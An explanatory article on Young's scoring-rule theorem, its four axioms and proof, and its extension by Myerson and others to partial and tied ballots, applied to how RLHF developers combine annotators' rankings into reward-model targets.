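# Young's Scoring-Rule Theorem and the Aggregation of Partial Human Rankings for Reward Models

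## What are scoring rules, partial rankings and reward-model targets?

A positional scoring rule is a voting method in which each voter ranks the options, each place in a ranking earns a fixed number of points, and the option with the highest total wins. Examples are plurality voting, where only first place earns a point, and the Borda rule, where points fall by one with each place. In 1975 H. P. Young proved that scoring rules are the only voting rules that satisfy a certain set of four conditions, called axioms. His proof assumes that every voter ranks every option without ties.

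AI developers also combine rankings. They ask people to judge a chatbot's answers and use the judgements to train a reward model, which gives each answer a number that later training is meant to raise. These judgements often contain ties and gaps, so it is not obvious that the theorem has any bearing on how developers should combine them.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and the developer asks three people to judge four possible answers, A, B, C and D. Tessa ranks them C, D, A, B from best to worst. Omar names B as his favourite and ranks no others. Ruth puts A first and B second and leaves the other two unranked. In *The Borda Class*, Terzopoulou and Endriss (2021) use ballots with the same pattern to show that the winner can depend on how one treats unranked options.

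### Kinds of ballot

Voting theorists call the options alternatives. A ballot is everything one person reports about them, and a profile is the collection of all the ballots. Tessa's ballot is a linear order, a ranking of all the alternatives without ties. It is written C ≻ D ≻ A ≻ B, where ≻ means "is strictly preferred to", and it gives a strict preference for each of the six pairs of alternatives. If Tessa had ranked C first, B last, and A and D tied in between, her ballot would have been a weak order, which ranks all the alternatives but allows ties.

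A partial order is a set of strict preferences that may leave some pairs uncompared. Nothing is preferred to itself, and the preferences are transitive, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Endriss and Fioravanti (2024), in *Voting with Partial Orders*, give the example of a phone user who prefers Instagram to Facebook, Facebook to TikTok, and Gmail to Yahoo, but cannot compare Uber with any of them. Uber belongs at the top with Instagram and Gmail because no app is preferred to it, and also at the bottom because it is not preferred to any other app. A single comparison ("A is better than B") is also a partial order, and is the most common ballot in reward modelling.

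Omar's and Ruth's ballots are top-truncated orders, which rank some alternatives strictly and place all the others below them, without ranking those others against each other. Placing the others below is an assumption. It turns the one letter Omar wrote into three preferences, for B over each of A, C and D, and Ruth's two letters into five. This is a fair reading if both of them looked at all four answers and stopped ranking after the ones they liked. If Omar never read D, the reading assigns him a preference for B over D that he never formed.

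A ballot's shape is the structure that remains when the names of the alternatives are removed. Omar's ballot ranks one alternative above three unordered ones, and Ruth's ranks two alternatives in order above an unordered pair. All linear orders on four alternatives have the same shape, but partial orders on four alternatives can have sixteen different shapes. A scoring rule can treat each shape differently.

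### Ties, refusals and questions nobody asked

Ruth's ballot doesn't compare C with D. She may have considered them equally good, which is a judged tie. She may have declined to compare them because C works fast but might damage the wool, D is gentle but takes all night, and she sees no common measure. Or the labelling tool may have asked only for her top two.

*Incompleteness and Incomparability in Preference Aggregation* (Pini, Rossi and colleagues, 2007) gives each of these its own symbol. A pair can be ordered one way or the other, tied (A = B), incomparable (A ∼ B), or not yet specified (A ? B). A biography and a novel may be incomparable because the standards for judging them differ too much, as may a fast, expensive laptop and a slow, cheap one. Preferences may be unspecified because an interview is still going on or because a person keeps some of them private. The question mark means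 that the developer doesn't yet know the relation, and further questions could replace it with any of the others that transitivity permits, whereas a tie or a refusal to compare is already an answer.

Ties and refusals are harder to tell apart, but a small change to one of the options often distinguishes them. If the price of the expensive laptop drops by a dollar, a buyer who had judged the two laptops exactly equal should now choose it, but the discount will probably change nothing for a buyer who could not compare them.

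Refusals to compare two options can violate the transitivity that a partial order requires. In Terzopoulou and Endriss (2019), *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight*, a poll respondent prefers the New York Times app to Facebook for news, and Facebook to Gmail for keeping up with friends, but cannot rank the Times against Gmail because they serve different purposes. Transitivity would imply a preference for the Times over Gmail that the respondent does not have. The paper therefore drops transitivity and requires only that ballots contain no cycles. It also distinguishes incomplete preferences from complete preferences that have been only partly collected, and recommends different methods for the two.

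Annotation forms rarely preserve these distinctions. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a common five-point scale with "tie" in the middle and an eight-point scale from early work that has no midpoint. On the eight-point scale, an annotator who finds two answers equal must still report a slight preference, which the developer then reduces to a win for one answer.

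On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors compare answers from two models and can vote for one or declare a tie. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes there and found a median tie rate of 11.4%. The median was 21.1% among closely matched pairs, as one would expect if a tie usually means "about equally good". Dropping the ties made the models look easier to tell apart than they were.

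Draws also depend on the question, not only on how close the models are. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) took 3,000 votes from the same site and had GPT-4.1 rate each question for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the least subjective ones, probably because almost any model can answer an easy question and two correct answers to a factual question look alike. These draws make it harder to rank the models, but they are less of a problem for a reward model, which scores answers, because two correct answers to an easy question may well deserve the same score. Refusals to compare are a worse problem, because a visitor who cannot compare two answers and presses "tie" leaves the same record as one who finds them equal.

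### Points for positions

A positional scoring rule gives points for positions on each ballot, adds them up, and selects the alternatives with the highest total. If $s_i(a)$ is the number of points that alternative $a$ earns from voter $i$'s ballot, the winners are

$$\arg\max_{a} \sum_i s_i(a).$$

There can be several winners, since totals can be equal. Plurality gives one point to the first-placed alternative and nothing to the rest. With $m$ alternatives, the Borda rule gives $m-1$ points for first place, $m-2$ for second, and so on down to 0 for last. Tessa's ballot therefore gives C 3 points, D 2, A 1 and B 0. Multiplying the points for every position by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the winners unchanged.

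Under plurality, the three jumper ballots produce a tie, because each person named a different favourite and A, B and C get one point each. The Borda rule needs a convention for how many points an unranked answer earns. The table gives the totals under three such conventions, each of which agrees with the ordinary Borda rule when everyone ranks every answer.

| Points for an unranked answer | A | B | C | D | Winner |
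|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | B |
| The points for the next free place | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | A and C |
| The average over the places left | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | A and B |

So the same three ballots produce three different sets of winners, and the ordinary Borda rule does not determine which convention is right.

The reason for the gaps matters. If Omar and Ruth ran out of time, and would have ranked the remaining answers below their stated favourites had the developer waited, each finished ballot would give out 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6 points, for a total of 18. B would get 5 of these, with three from Omar, two from Ruth and none from Tessa. The other three answers would split the remaining 13, so at least one would get 5 or more. B therefore could not win alone however Omar and Ruth finished their ballots, even though it wins alone under the zero convention. That looks like a defect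 if they ran out of time, but much less clearly so if Omar meant that B was the only answer worth having.

Endriss and Fioravanti use a definition of positional scoring rules that covers all partial orders. An alternative's points may depend on its position in the ballot but not on its name, and each ballot shape may have its own list of points. When all ballots are linear orders, the same list applies to every voter. With partial ballots, the definition allows a rule to give Omar's favourite 3 points, or 300, while Tessa's gets 3.

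### How a reward model comes out of human judgements

No one has written down a formula for a good answer, but people can often tell which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these judgments to train chatbots. It starts with a language model that can already follow instructions and, in outline, works as follows.

1. The developer collects judgements. Annotators see a prompt with two or more responses and report which they prefer.
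2. The developer fits a number, the reward, to each response. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. Training adjusts it until the responses that annotators preferred tend to get the higher numbers.
3. The chatbot writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the chatbot towards responses with higher scores. No annotator needs to see these new responses.

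The link between numbers and judgements in the middle step is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each comparison as partly random. If responses $i$ and $j$ have rewards $r_i$ and $r_j$, the chance that an annotator prefers $i$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in rewards, written $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Fitting the model means choosing the rewards that make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every reward changes none of the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between rewards.

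A training target is what the reward model is fitted to match. It may be a label ("A beat B"), a weight on that label, or a score. Ballots do not arrive in this form, so the developer has to convert them. Splitting the jumper ballots into pairs, for instance, would give six labels from Tessa, five from Ruth and three from Omar, so Omar would have half as many labels as Tessa because he wrote less. The developer might count a judged tie as half a win for each side, or discard it. These are engineering choices, but they have the same kind of effect as choosing between the rows of the table above.

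### Annotators as voters

The vocabulary of voting carries over to reward modelling fairly directly.

| In voting | In reward modelling |
|---|---|
| Alternative | A candidate response to a prompt |
| Voter | An annotator |
| Ballot | Everything one annotator reports about the responses to that prompt |
| Profile | All the annotators' reports on that prompt |
| Voting rule | The procedure that turns the reports into rewards |

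This mapping treats each prompt as a separate small election. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, instead count each prompt-response pair as one alternative, because the developer wants a single function that can score any response to any prompt. Separate elections are closer to the data, since annotators compare responses to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences between scores, so these comparisons alone cannot determine whether a good answer about wool should score higher than a good answer about tax.

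The voting rule is the hardest item to locate because annotators' judgements can be combined at different stages. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), when several annotators judge the same task, developers typically combine their judgements before training the reward model. Otherwise, the judgements are combined as the model is fitted. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) therefore treats RLHF as a form of voting in which the rule is set by the loss function, the formula that measures how badly the rewards fit the data.

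The comparison with elections has limits, and Dai and Fleisig list several. An election has a fixed set of candidates, and theorists often assume that every voter knows all of them. In RLHF each annotator sees only a few of the possible responses and few annotators see any given response. An election also ends with a winner, while RLHF has to produce a function that can score responses nobody has judged. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, build these features into a formal model. Each voter has a ranking of everything, the developer observes only a finite list of comparisons from it, and the voting rule returns a reward function. (The voters in their paper need not be people. They can be written principles such as "prefer the more helpful response".)

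Whether Young's theorem matters for reward models depends on whether it still holds when ballots are partial and whether its axioms still give good reasons for choosing a rule. The early proofs do not settle the first question. Myerson (1995) notes in *Axiomatic derivation of scoring rules without the ordering assumption* that both Young and John Smith, who published a similar result in 1973, assumed that a voter can submit only a rank ordering. On the second question, a condition that seems fair when every voter has seen the full list of candidates may seem less fair when three annotators read one response and only one read another.

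## What did Young prove, and what does each axiom contribute?

Young's theorem is about rules that turn a profile into a set of winners. Let $f(P)$ be the set of winners for the profile $P$, and let $P+Q$ be the profile formed by pooling the ballots of two separate groups of voters with profiles $P$ and $Q$. Every ballot is a linear order on the same $m$ alternatives. Any finite number of people may vote, and there is always at least one winner. Theorem 1 of Young's *Social Choice Scoring Functions* (1975) has two parts.

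1. A rule is anonymous, neutral and consistent if and only if it is a scoring rule, possibly with further scoring rules to break its ties.
2. Such a rule is also continuous if and only if a single list of points, $(s_1, \dots, s_m)$, determines the winners.

Plurality with a Borda tie-break falls under the first part but not the second. If plurality produces several winners, the rule picks the one with the highest Borda total. Theorists call such a rule a composite scoring rule, and call a rule with one list of points a simple scoring rule.

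Scoring rules satisfy the axioms, which is easy to check because points add up across groups. The converse is harder to prove, since none of the axioms involves points.

Two years before Young's theorem, Smith (1973), in *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate*, gave necessary and sufficient conditions for a rule to be a "point system" or a "generalized point system", Smith's names for simple and composite scoring rules. Chebotarev and Shamis (1997), whose survey *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation* covers more than forty such results, list Smith's as a theorem about rules that rank all the alternatives and Young's as one about rules that choose a set of winners. Young also published a ranking version in 1974, and Merlin (2003), in *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules*, finds the proof there shorter and clearer than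 Smith's. Smith wrote "separability" for consistency and "Archimedean" for continuity, while Myerson prefers "reinforcement" and "overwhelming majority".

### Anonymity and neutrality

Anonymity means that $f(Q)=f(P)$ whenever $Q$ contains the same ballots as $P$, regardless of who cast them. The rule can therefore use only the number of people who submitted each ranking. Neutrality means that $f(\sigma(P))=\sigma(f(P))$ for every renaming $\sigma$ of the alternatives. For example, swapping A and B on every ballot swaps them in the result.

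In Young's theorem, anonymity ensures that the same list of points applies to every voter, and neutrality ensures that the points depend on an alternative's position, not its name. Neither axiom is the reason points are added. A rule that counts a senior annotator's ballot twice isn't anonymous, but it is still neutral and consistent because weighted points can be added just as unweighted ones can. A rule that gives A an extra half point on every ballot is anonymous and consistent but not neutral.

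Together the two axioms also force some ties. Suppose the three ballots are A ≻ B ≻ C, B ≻ C ≻ A and C ≻ A ≻ B. Renaming A as B, B as C, and C as A gives the same three ballots in a different order. If A wins, B must win too, and then so must C, so all three tie. This profile is a Condorcet cycle, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who saw that majority preferences can run in a circle. Here two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

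### Consistency and the two committees

Consistency is the condition that

$$f(P+Q)=f(P)\cap f(Q)\quad\text{whenever}\quad f(P)\cap f(Q)\neq\varnothing.$$

The argument for consistency is that if two committees meet separately and reach the same conclusion, they should still reach it when they meet together, as Young and Levenglick (1977) put it in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*. The condition also applies to ties. If one committee finds A and B equally good and the other prefers B, the joint meeting must choose B alone.

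Copeland's rule breaks this condition. It compares every pair of alternatives by majority vote and elects the alternative with the highest number of wins minus losses. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024) gives an example of this failure with only four voters.

| Voters | Ballots | A v B | A v C | B v C | Copeland winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
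| First committee | A ≻ B ≻ C, B ≻ A ≻ C | 1–1 | 2–0 | 2–0 | A and B |
| Second committee | A ≻ B ≻ C, B ≻ C ≻ A | 1–1 | 1–1 | 2–0 | B |
| Both together | all four | 2–2 | 3–1 | 4–0 | A and B |

B is the only winner the committees have in common, so B should win alone when their votes are combined. But Copeland's rule ignores the size of a victory, so A's draw with C in the second committee no longer counts against A once the first committee's votes turn it into a win.

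A supporter of Copeland's rule might not mind, because B still wins. The next example, also from Brandt and colleagues, is harder to dismiss.

| Voters | Ballots | A v B | A v C | B v C | Copeland winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First six | A ≻ B ≻ C, B ≻ C ≻ A, C ≻ A ≻ B, two of each | 4–2 | 2–4 | 4–2 | A, B and C |
| Other three | A ≻ C ≻ B twice, C ≻ A ≻ B once | 3–0 | 2–1 | 0–3 | A |
| All nine | | 7–2 | 4–5 | 4–5 | C |

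Both groups accept A, but together they elect C. Under the Borda rule, each alternative gets 6 points from the first group. The second group adds 5 for A, 4 for C and none for B, so A wins with 11 points to C's 10.

A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other one by majority vote. Every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one has the same problem as Copeland. In the example, A is the Condorcet winner in the group of three, and C is the Condorcet winner in the group of nine. The rule must choose something for the first six ballots, and since they treat the three alternatives alike, we can label an alternative it chooses A. The rest of the example is then the same. Young and Levenglick had already proved that no rule of this kind is consistent, and Brandt and colleagues worked out how many voters it takes to show this with three alternatives. Eight are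 enough for any such rule, and five if the rule is also anonymous and neutral.

So consistency and majority rule conflict, and the dispute is over how to treat the six cyclic ballots. Anonymity and neutrality make them a three-way tie, so under a consistent rule, adding them to any profile must leave its winners unchanged. But four of those six voters prefer C to A. Condorcet's supporters can reply that these preferences should count once other ballots have broken the cycle, and that the committees' verdicts are a poor summary of what their members think.

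Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko (2018), in *Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules*, defend consistency on the ground that rejecting it would mean treating large and small societies differently. This seems too quick as an objection to Copeland's rule, which gives the same winners if every voter is copied a thousand times. Copeland's rule does not guarantee that a group's ballots push the result in the same direction regardless of which other ballots they are combined with. Defenders and critics of consistency disagree about whether a voting rule should guarantee this.

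Consistency also excludes rules that eliminate alternatives in rounds. Smith studied runoffs that use a point system to decide who drops out in each round and found that they satisfy only very weak forms of separability.

### Continuity and tie-breaking

Continuity is the condition that for any profiles $P$ and $Q$ there is a number $N$ such that

$$f(nP+Q)\subseteq f(P)\quad\text{for all } n\geq N,$$

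where $nP$ stands for $n$ copies of $P$. If $P$ has a single winner, enough copies of $P$ will elect it whatever the voters in $Q$ want. If $P$ has several winners, the voters in $Q$ may still choose between them.

The standard way to break this condition is with a tie-breaking rule. In Merlin's example with three alternatives, the one with the most first places wins, and ties go to the one with the most second places. Let $P$ consist of two ballots, A ≻ B ≻ C and B ≻ C ≻ A. A and B have one first place each, but B also has a second place and A has none, so B wins. Let $Q$ be a single ballot, A ≻ B ≻ C. When $Q$ is added to $n$ copies of $P$, A has $n+1$ first places and B has $n$, so A wins however large $n$ is.

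Someone who believes that second places should matter only when first places are level will not see this as a fault, though it sounds like a serious one. The million pairs of voters left the candidates exactly level on first places, and a single vote does sometimes decide an election. Continuity in effect rules out the view that one kind of support has absolute priority over another.

Continuity also makes little practical difference. If no more than $N$ people will ever vote, a rule can give 1 point for first place, $1/(N+1)$ for second and nothing for third. All the second places together are worth less than one first place, so this simple scoring rule always has the same winners as the composite one. The two can differ only when there is no limit on the number of voters. Most of the theorem's restriction on voting rules comes from consistency, and continuity only rules out breaking ties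 with further scoring rules.

### How the proof works

The ranking version is easier to follow, and Merlin sets it out in full. The rule now returns a ranking of the alternatives, possibly with ties, and consistency applies to each pair. If one group ranks A above B and another ranks A above B or ties them, the merged group ranks A above B. If both groups tie them, so does the merged group.

The first step is to write profiles as vectors. There are $m!$ linear orders on $m$ alternatives, and anonymity means that only the number of voters with each order matters, so a profile is a list of $m!$ whole numbers. With three alternatives there are six orders, and merging two committees means adding their lists of six numbers.

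The proof next extends the rule to negative and fractional numbers of voters. Let $e$ be the profile in which each of the $m!$ orders appears exactly once. Every renaming of the alternatives leaves $e$ unchanged, so they all tie, and by consistency adding $e$ to a profile doesn't change the result. We can therefore define the result of $P-e$ as the result of $P$. With three alternatives, subtracting one voter with A ≻ B ≻ C has the same effect as adding one voter with each of the other five orders. Copying every ballot $k$ times doesn't change the result either, so we can define the result of $P/k$ as the result of $P$. The rule now gives a result for every list of $m!$ rational numbers, which lets us treat the problem as one of geometry.

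The reduction to positions comes next, and it is where majority comparisons drop out. For each profile, draw up a matrix that records how often each alternative holds each position. The claim is that if A and B hold every position equally often, they must tie. With three alternatives, one can build every profile of this kind by adding, subtracting and scaling four small ones:

- the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C, B ≻ C ≻ A, C ≻ A ≻ B
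- the reverse cycle A ≻ C ≻ B, C ≻ B ≻ A, B ≻ A ≻ C
- the pair C ≻ A ≻ B, C ≻ B ≻ A
- the pair A ≻ C ≻ B, B ≻ C ≻ A.

Swapping the names A and B leaves each of the two pairs unchanged, so by neutrality A and B must tie. In a cycle, if A ranked above B, neutrality would also require B above C and C above A. No ranking can satisfy all three, so these candidates tie as well. By consistency, these ties also hold in every combination of the four.

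It follows that the order of A and B depends only on the numbers

$$d_i = (\text{times A is in position } i) - (\text{times B is in position } i),\qquad i=1,\dots,m.$$

If two profiles have the same $d_i$, they differ by a profile in which A and B tie, and adding such a profile doesn't change the outcome.

A five-ballot profile in Brandt and colleagues' paper illustrates this. Two voters have A ≻ B ≻ C, and one each has B ≻ A ≻ C, B ≻ C ≻ A and C ≻ A ≻ B. A and B each have two first places, two second places and one third place, so every scoring rule gives them the same total, however it assigns points and however many tie-breaks it uses. Yet A beats B by 3 votes to 2, and beats C by the same margin. The axioms remove the information about who ranked above whom on the same ballot.

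Take the set of all vectors $d=(d_1,\dots,d_m)$ for which A ranks above B. By consistency, the set contains the sum of any two of its vectors and every positive multiple of each. It is therefore a convex cone, a wedge with its tip at zero. (When a rule chooses winners instead of ranking, the profiles at which A is among the winners form a convex cone for the same reason.) Swapping A and B reverses the sign of every $d_i$, so the vectors for which B ranks above A form the opposite wedge.

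The two wedges can't overlap, and unless the rule always declares everything tied, only a thin boundary of ties can separate them. If ties between A and B filled a whole region, we could take a profile well inside it and add a tiny fraction of a profile for which the rule ranks A above B. The sum would still be inside the region, so A and B should tie. But by consistency, combining a tie with a win for A gives a win for A, so they can't tie.

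A standard theorem in geometry provides a flat boundary between two convex sets whose interiors don't overlap. Here it passes through zero, so there are numbers $s_1,\dots,s_m$ such that A ranks above B whenever

$$\sum_i s_i d_i > 0,$$

and B ranks above A whenever the sum is negative. But this sum is just A's total minus B's total when position $i$ earns $s_i$ points. That is how points get into a theorem whose axioms do not refer to them. By neutrality, the same numbers work for every other pair of alternatives.

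Only the boundary remains, where the totals are equal. Each point on it is the limit of points where A ranks above B and also of points where B ranks above A, so under continuity A and B must tie there, and one list of scores is enough. Without continuity, the rule may prefer A at some boundary points and B at others. The same argument then applies within the boundary, which has one dimension fewer, and produces a second list of scores that breaks the ties left by the first. Repeating the argument produces at most $m-1$ lists in total, so with three alternatives there are never more than two.

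The proof uses full rankings at several points. Renaming the alternatives can turn any linear order into any other, so fixing the points for one ballot fixes them for all. Each ballot also has exactly one alternative in each of the $m$ positions, so the $d_i$ always add up to zero, and Merlin can build the cycles by rotating A, B and whichever alternative is in last place. Omar's ballot in the jumper example ranks only B, so it has no single alternative in last place, and no renaming can turn it into Tessa's full ranking of four answers.

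### What the axioms leave undecided

The theorem does not require higher positions to earn more points. A rule that gives one point for last place and none for the others satisfies all four axioms, and so does a rule that gives no points and always declares a tie. Smith showed that a point system is monotonic, meaning that moving an alternative up on a ballot never hurts it, exactly when a higher position never earns fewer points than a lower one. Many authors build this condition into the definition of a scoring rule. Skowron and colleagues point out that Young's theorem would then need a further axiom, such as a form of the Pareto principle, by which an alternative that everyone prefers to another should not do worse than it.

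Even with the points in the right order, a list of $m$ points leaves $m-2$ numbers to choose, because adding the same constant to every number, or multiplying every number by the same positive constant, changes no result. With three alternatives, and more points for first place than for last, every list is equivalent to $(1,t,0)$. Plurality has $t=0$, the Borda rule has $t=1/2$, and $t=1$ amounts to a vote against one's least favourite. For the four jumper answers, there would be two numbers to choose.

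The choice of $t$ can decide the winner. Suppose three people have A ≻ B ≻ C and two have B ≻ C ≻ A. A gets 3 points, B gets $2+3t$ and C gets $2t$. A wins if $t$ is below 1/3, and B wins if it is above. The four axioms allow both results. Young needed different axioms to single out the Borda rule in 1974.

In other cases the choice of $t$ doesn't change the winner. Brandt and colleagues give a profile with eleven voters: four have A ≻ B ≻ C, three have B ≻ C ≻ A, two have B ≻ A ≻ C and two have C ≻ A ≻ B. The totals are $4+4t$ for A, $5+4t$ for B and $2+3t$ for C, so B wins for every $t$ from 0 to 1. But majorities of 6 to 5 prefer A to B and A to C. Someone who thinks A should win has to give up one of the axioms, because no choice of $t$ makes A win.

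The theorem also depends on there being no limit on the number of voters. Brandt and colleagues found that with three alternatives and at most four voters in total, some rules that always elect a Condorcet winner are anonymous, neutral and consistent. One is Black's rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. A developer who treats each prompt as a separate election, with three responses and three annotators, could therefore use Black's rule without ever seeing it violate consistency. Violations appear when the same rule is also applied to larger groups.

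## Does the theorem still hold when rankings are partial or tied?

Anonymity, neutrality, consistency and continuity still lead to scoring rules when ballots contain gaps or ties, but the result is much weaker because each ballot shape gets its own list of points and the axioms don't restrict how the lists relate to each other. A rule that satisfies all four axioms can count a single comparison a hundred times as heavily as a full ranking, or ignore the comparison.

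### Ballots of any kind

Young's proof works only for full rankings, but Myerson found one that assumes nothing about what a ballot looks like. He was motivated by approval voting, in which voters mark as many alternatives as they like and the one with the most marks wins. Approval voting adds up points, but Young's theorem doesn't cover it because a voter's ranking doesn't determine the ballot. For example, of two people who rank A above B above C, one who values them at 1, 0.1 and 0 might mark only A, while one who values them at 1, 0.9 and 0 might mark A and B.

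Myerson assumes only that there is a finite set $V$ of possible ballots. They could be partial orders, lists of approved alternatives or coloured cards. A profile $\alpha$ records how many people cast each ballot $v$, so anonymity holds automatically. A scoring rule now has a number $S_i(v)$ for every alternative $i$ and ballot $v$, and its winners are

$$\arg\max_{i}\sum_{v\in V} S_i(v)\,\alpha(v).$$

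Consistency and continuity need no rewording. Neutrality does, since a ballot such as a coloured card doesn't name any alternatives. Myerson requires that, for every renaming of the alternatives, some relabelling of the ballots renames the winners in the same way. Every rule that meets these conditions is a scoring rule.

Myerson also argues for consistency without mentioning committees. Suppose Omar is deciding whether to rank only B or to rank all four jumper answers. If the longer ballot would help C against A given one set of other people's ballots, it should not help A against C given another set. Myerson calls this condition nonreversal. Copeland's rule does not satisfy it. Nonreversal is equivalent to consistency for any rule that declares a complete tie when nobody votes.

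### From head-to-head balances to points

The proof first finds numbers that settle each contest between two alternatives, and then shows that these numbers fit together into points.

For two alternatives $i$ and $j$, subtracting the ballot counts of a profile that elects $i$ alone from those of a profile that elects $j$ alone gives a list of numbers, one for each kind of ballot. No weighted average of such lists is all zeros. If one were, clearing the fractions would give two identical piles of ballots, one made up of profiles that elect $j$ alone and the other of profiles that elect $i$ alone. By consistency, the first pile would elect $j$ alone and the second would elect $i$ alone, which is impossible because the piles are identical.

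The lists and their averages therefore form a convex set that does not contain zero. As in the proof of Young's theorem, some hyperplane through zero has the whole set on one side. Its coefficients are the numbers we want, one for each ballot. The coefficient $s_{ij}(v)$ measures how much ballot $v$ helps $j$ against $i$. Myerson calls the functions $s_{ij}$ bilateral balances.

Continuity links the balances to the winners. Suppose $j$ wins alone in the profile $\beta$. Enough copies of $\beta$ will still elect $j$ after someone adds a profile that elects $i$. Subtracting that added profile leaves only the copies of $\beta$, so $j$'s total balance against $i$ in $\beta$ can't be negative. A few more steps of this kind show that $j$ is among the winners exactly when

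$$\sum_{v\in V} s_{ij}(v)\,\alpha(v)\ \geq\ 0\quad\text{for every other alternative } i.$$

This is not yet a scoring rule. With points, A's lead over C always equals A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. Balances need not add up this way, and they could even form a cycle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A.

Neutrality rules out a circle in which some combination of ballots puts $i$ ahead of $h$, $j$ ahead of $i$, and $h$ ahead of $j$. Unless the rule always declares everything tied, neutrality and the other axioms imply that any set of alternatives can be the exact set of winners in some profile, and that this profile can include every kind of ballot. Suppose we add the circular combination to enough copies of a profile in which exactly $h$, $i$ and $j$ win. By continuity, no other alternative can win. But each of the three now has a negative balance against one of the others,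 so none of them can win either. This is a contradiction, because a voting rule must always have a winner.

So the three inequalities that describe the circle have no common solution. The duality theorem of linear programming says that when this happens, some combination of the inequalities cancels out. Here there are positive numbers $\lambda$, $\mu$ and $\nu$ such that, for every ballot $v$,

$$\lambda\, s_{hi}(v)+\mu\, s_{ij}(v)+\nu\, s_{jh}(v)=0.$$

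The balances add up once they are on the same scale. To find that scale, Myerson takes a profile in which every alternative except $h$ wins, and rescales the balances against $h$ so that each winner leads $h$ by exactly 1. If $S_h(v)=0$ and $S_i(v)$ is the rescaled $s_{hi}(v)$, then every $s_{ij}(v)$ is a positive multiple of $S_j(v)-S_i(v)$. An alternative $j$ therefore has no negative balance exactly when its total $S_j(v)$ is the highest.

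### What happens without neutrality

Myerson shows that balances can form a cycle if the rule is not neutral. The example has four alternatives, here called W, X, Y and Z, and each voter submits a red, yellow or blue card. For each pair of alternatives, the table shows how much each card adds to the first one's balance against the second.

| Contest | Red | Yellow | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| W against X | 2 | 0 | −1 |
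| X against Y | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Y against W | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Z against W | −1 | −9 | 23 |
| Z against X | 23 | −1 | −9 |
| Z against Y | −9 | 23 | −1 |

With one card of each colour, W beats X, X beats Y and Y beats W, each by 1. Z beats all three by 13, so Z wins despite this cycle. Z also wins whenever the colours are close to balanced, that is, when the proportions of red, yellow and blue cards lie within the triangle with corners 1:5:2, 2:1:5 and 5:2:1.

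This rule satisfies consistency and continuity, and each alternative can win alone, but no assignment of points can reproduce it. With ten yellow cards, W and X tie for the win. Adding a red card makes W the only winner, and then adding two blue cards restores the tie. If cards gave points, a yellow card would give W and X the same number, and a red card would put W ahead of X by as much as two blue cards put X ahead of W. With one card of each colour, W would then have more points than X. By the same reasoning with the colours rotated, X would have more than Y, and Y more than W, which is impossible.

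Three ballots are too few to treat four alternatives alike. Z wins whenever the cycle occurs, so the cycle never leaves an election without a winner. No profile makes W, X and Y the exact set of winners, so the proof step that used such a profile fails.

The usual neutrality condition may have no clear meaning if the labelling tool limits which comparisons annotators can make. Suppose they can compare A with B and A with C, but never B with C. Swapping the names A and B turns the ballot A ≻ C into B ≻ C, which nobody can cast. The theorem needs the set of possible ballots to stay the same when responses are renamed, even if the ballots people actually cast do not.

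The theorem assumes neutrality, but some scoring rules are not neutral. In Myerson's example, a vote for the second of three alternatives counts $\sqrt{2}$ times as much as a vote for the first, and a vote for the third counts $\sqrt{3}$ times as much. Myerson also proposed a transitivity condition that all scoring rules satisfy and the card rule violates, but did not know whether it could replace neutrality in the theorem.

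Without continuity, the result resembles the first part of Young's theorem. In *Variable-population voting rules*, Pivato (2011) proves that consistency alone is equivalent to having balances, and that with a form of neutrality, consistency is equivalent to having scores. These scores can come from any ordered system with addition and subtraction, not just the ordinary numbers. For example, plurality with a Borda tie-break can be expressed using pairs of numbers in which the second entry matters only if the first entries are equal.

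### Points for places in a shape

Myerson's theorem establishes that each ballot gives out points, but not that the points depend on position. *Strategic Manipulation with Incomplete Preferences* (Kruger and Terzopoulou, 2020) supplies that step for partial orders by proving that a rule is a positional scoring rule if and only if it is anonymous, neutral, consistent and continuous. Its ballots may contain any strict preferences without cycles, even if these are not transitive.

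The proof starts from Myerson's scores and shows that the alternatives' names can't matter. It pairs any ballot with a twin in which A and B are swapped, then adds a large set of other ballots that is unchanged by the swap and puts A and B level, far ahead of every other alternative. The whole profile is then unchanged by the swap, so by neutrality A and B must tie. A's lead over B on the first ballot therefore equals B's lead over A on the twin. A similar argument covers a third alternative's lead over each of them, so all leads depend only on position. The scores themselves might still differ by a constant between a ballot and its twin, but subtracting that constant doesn't change any result.

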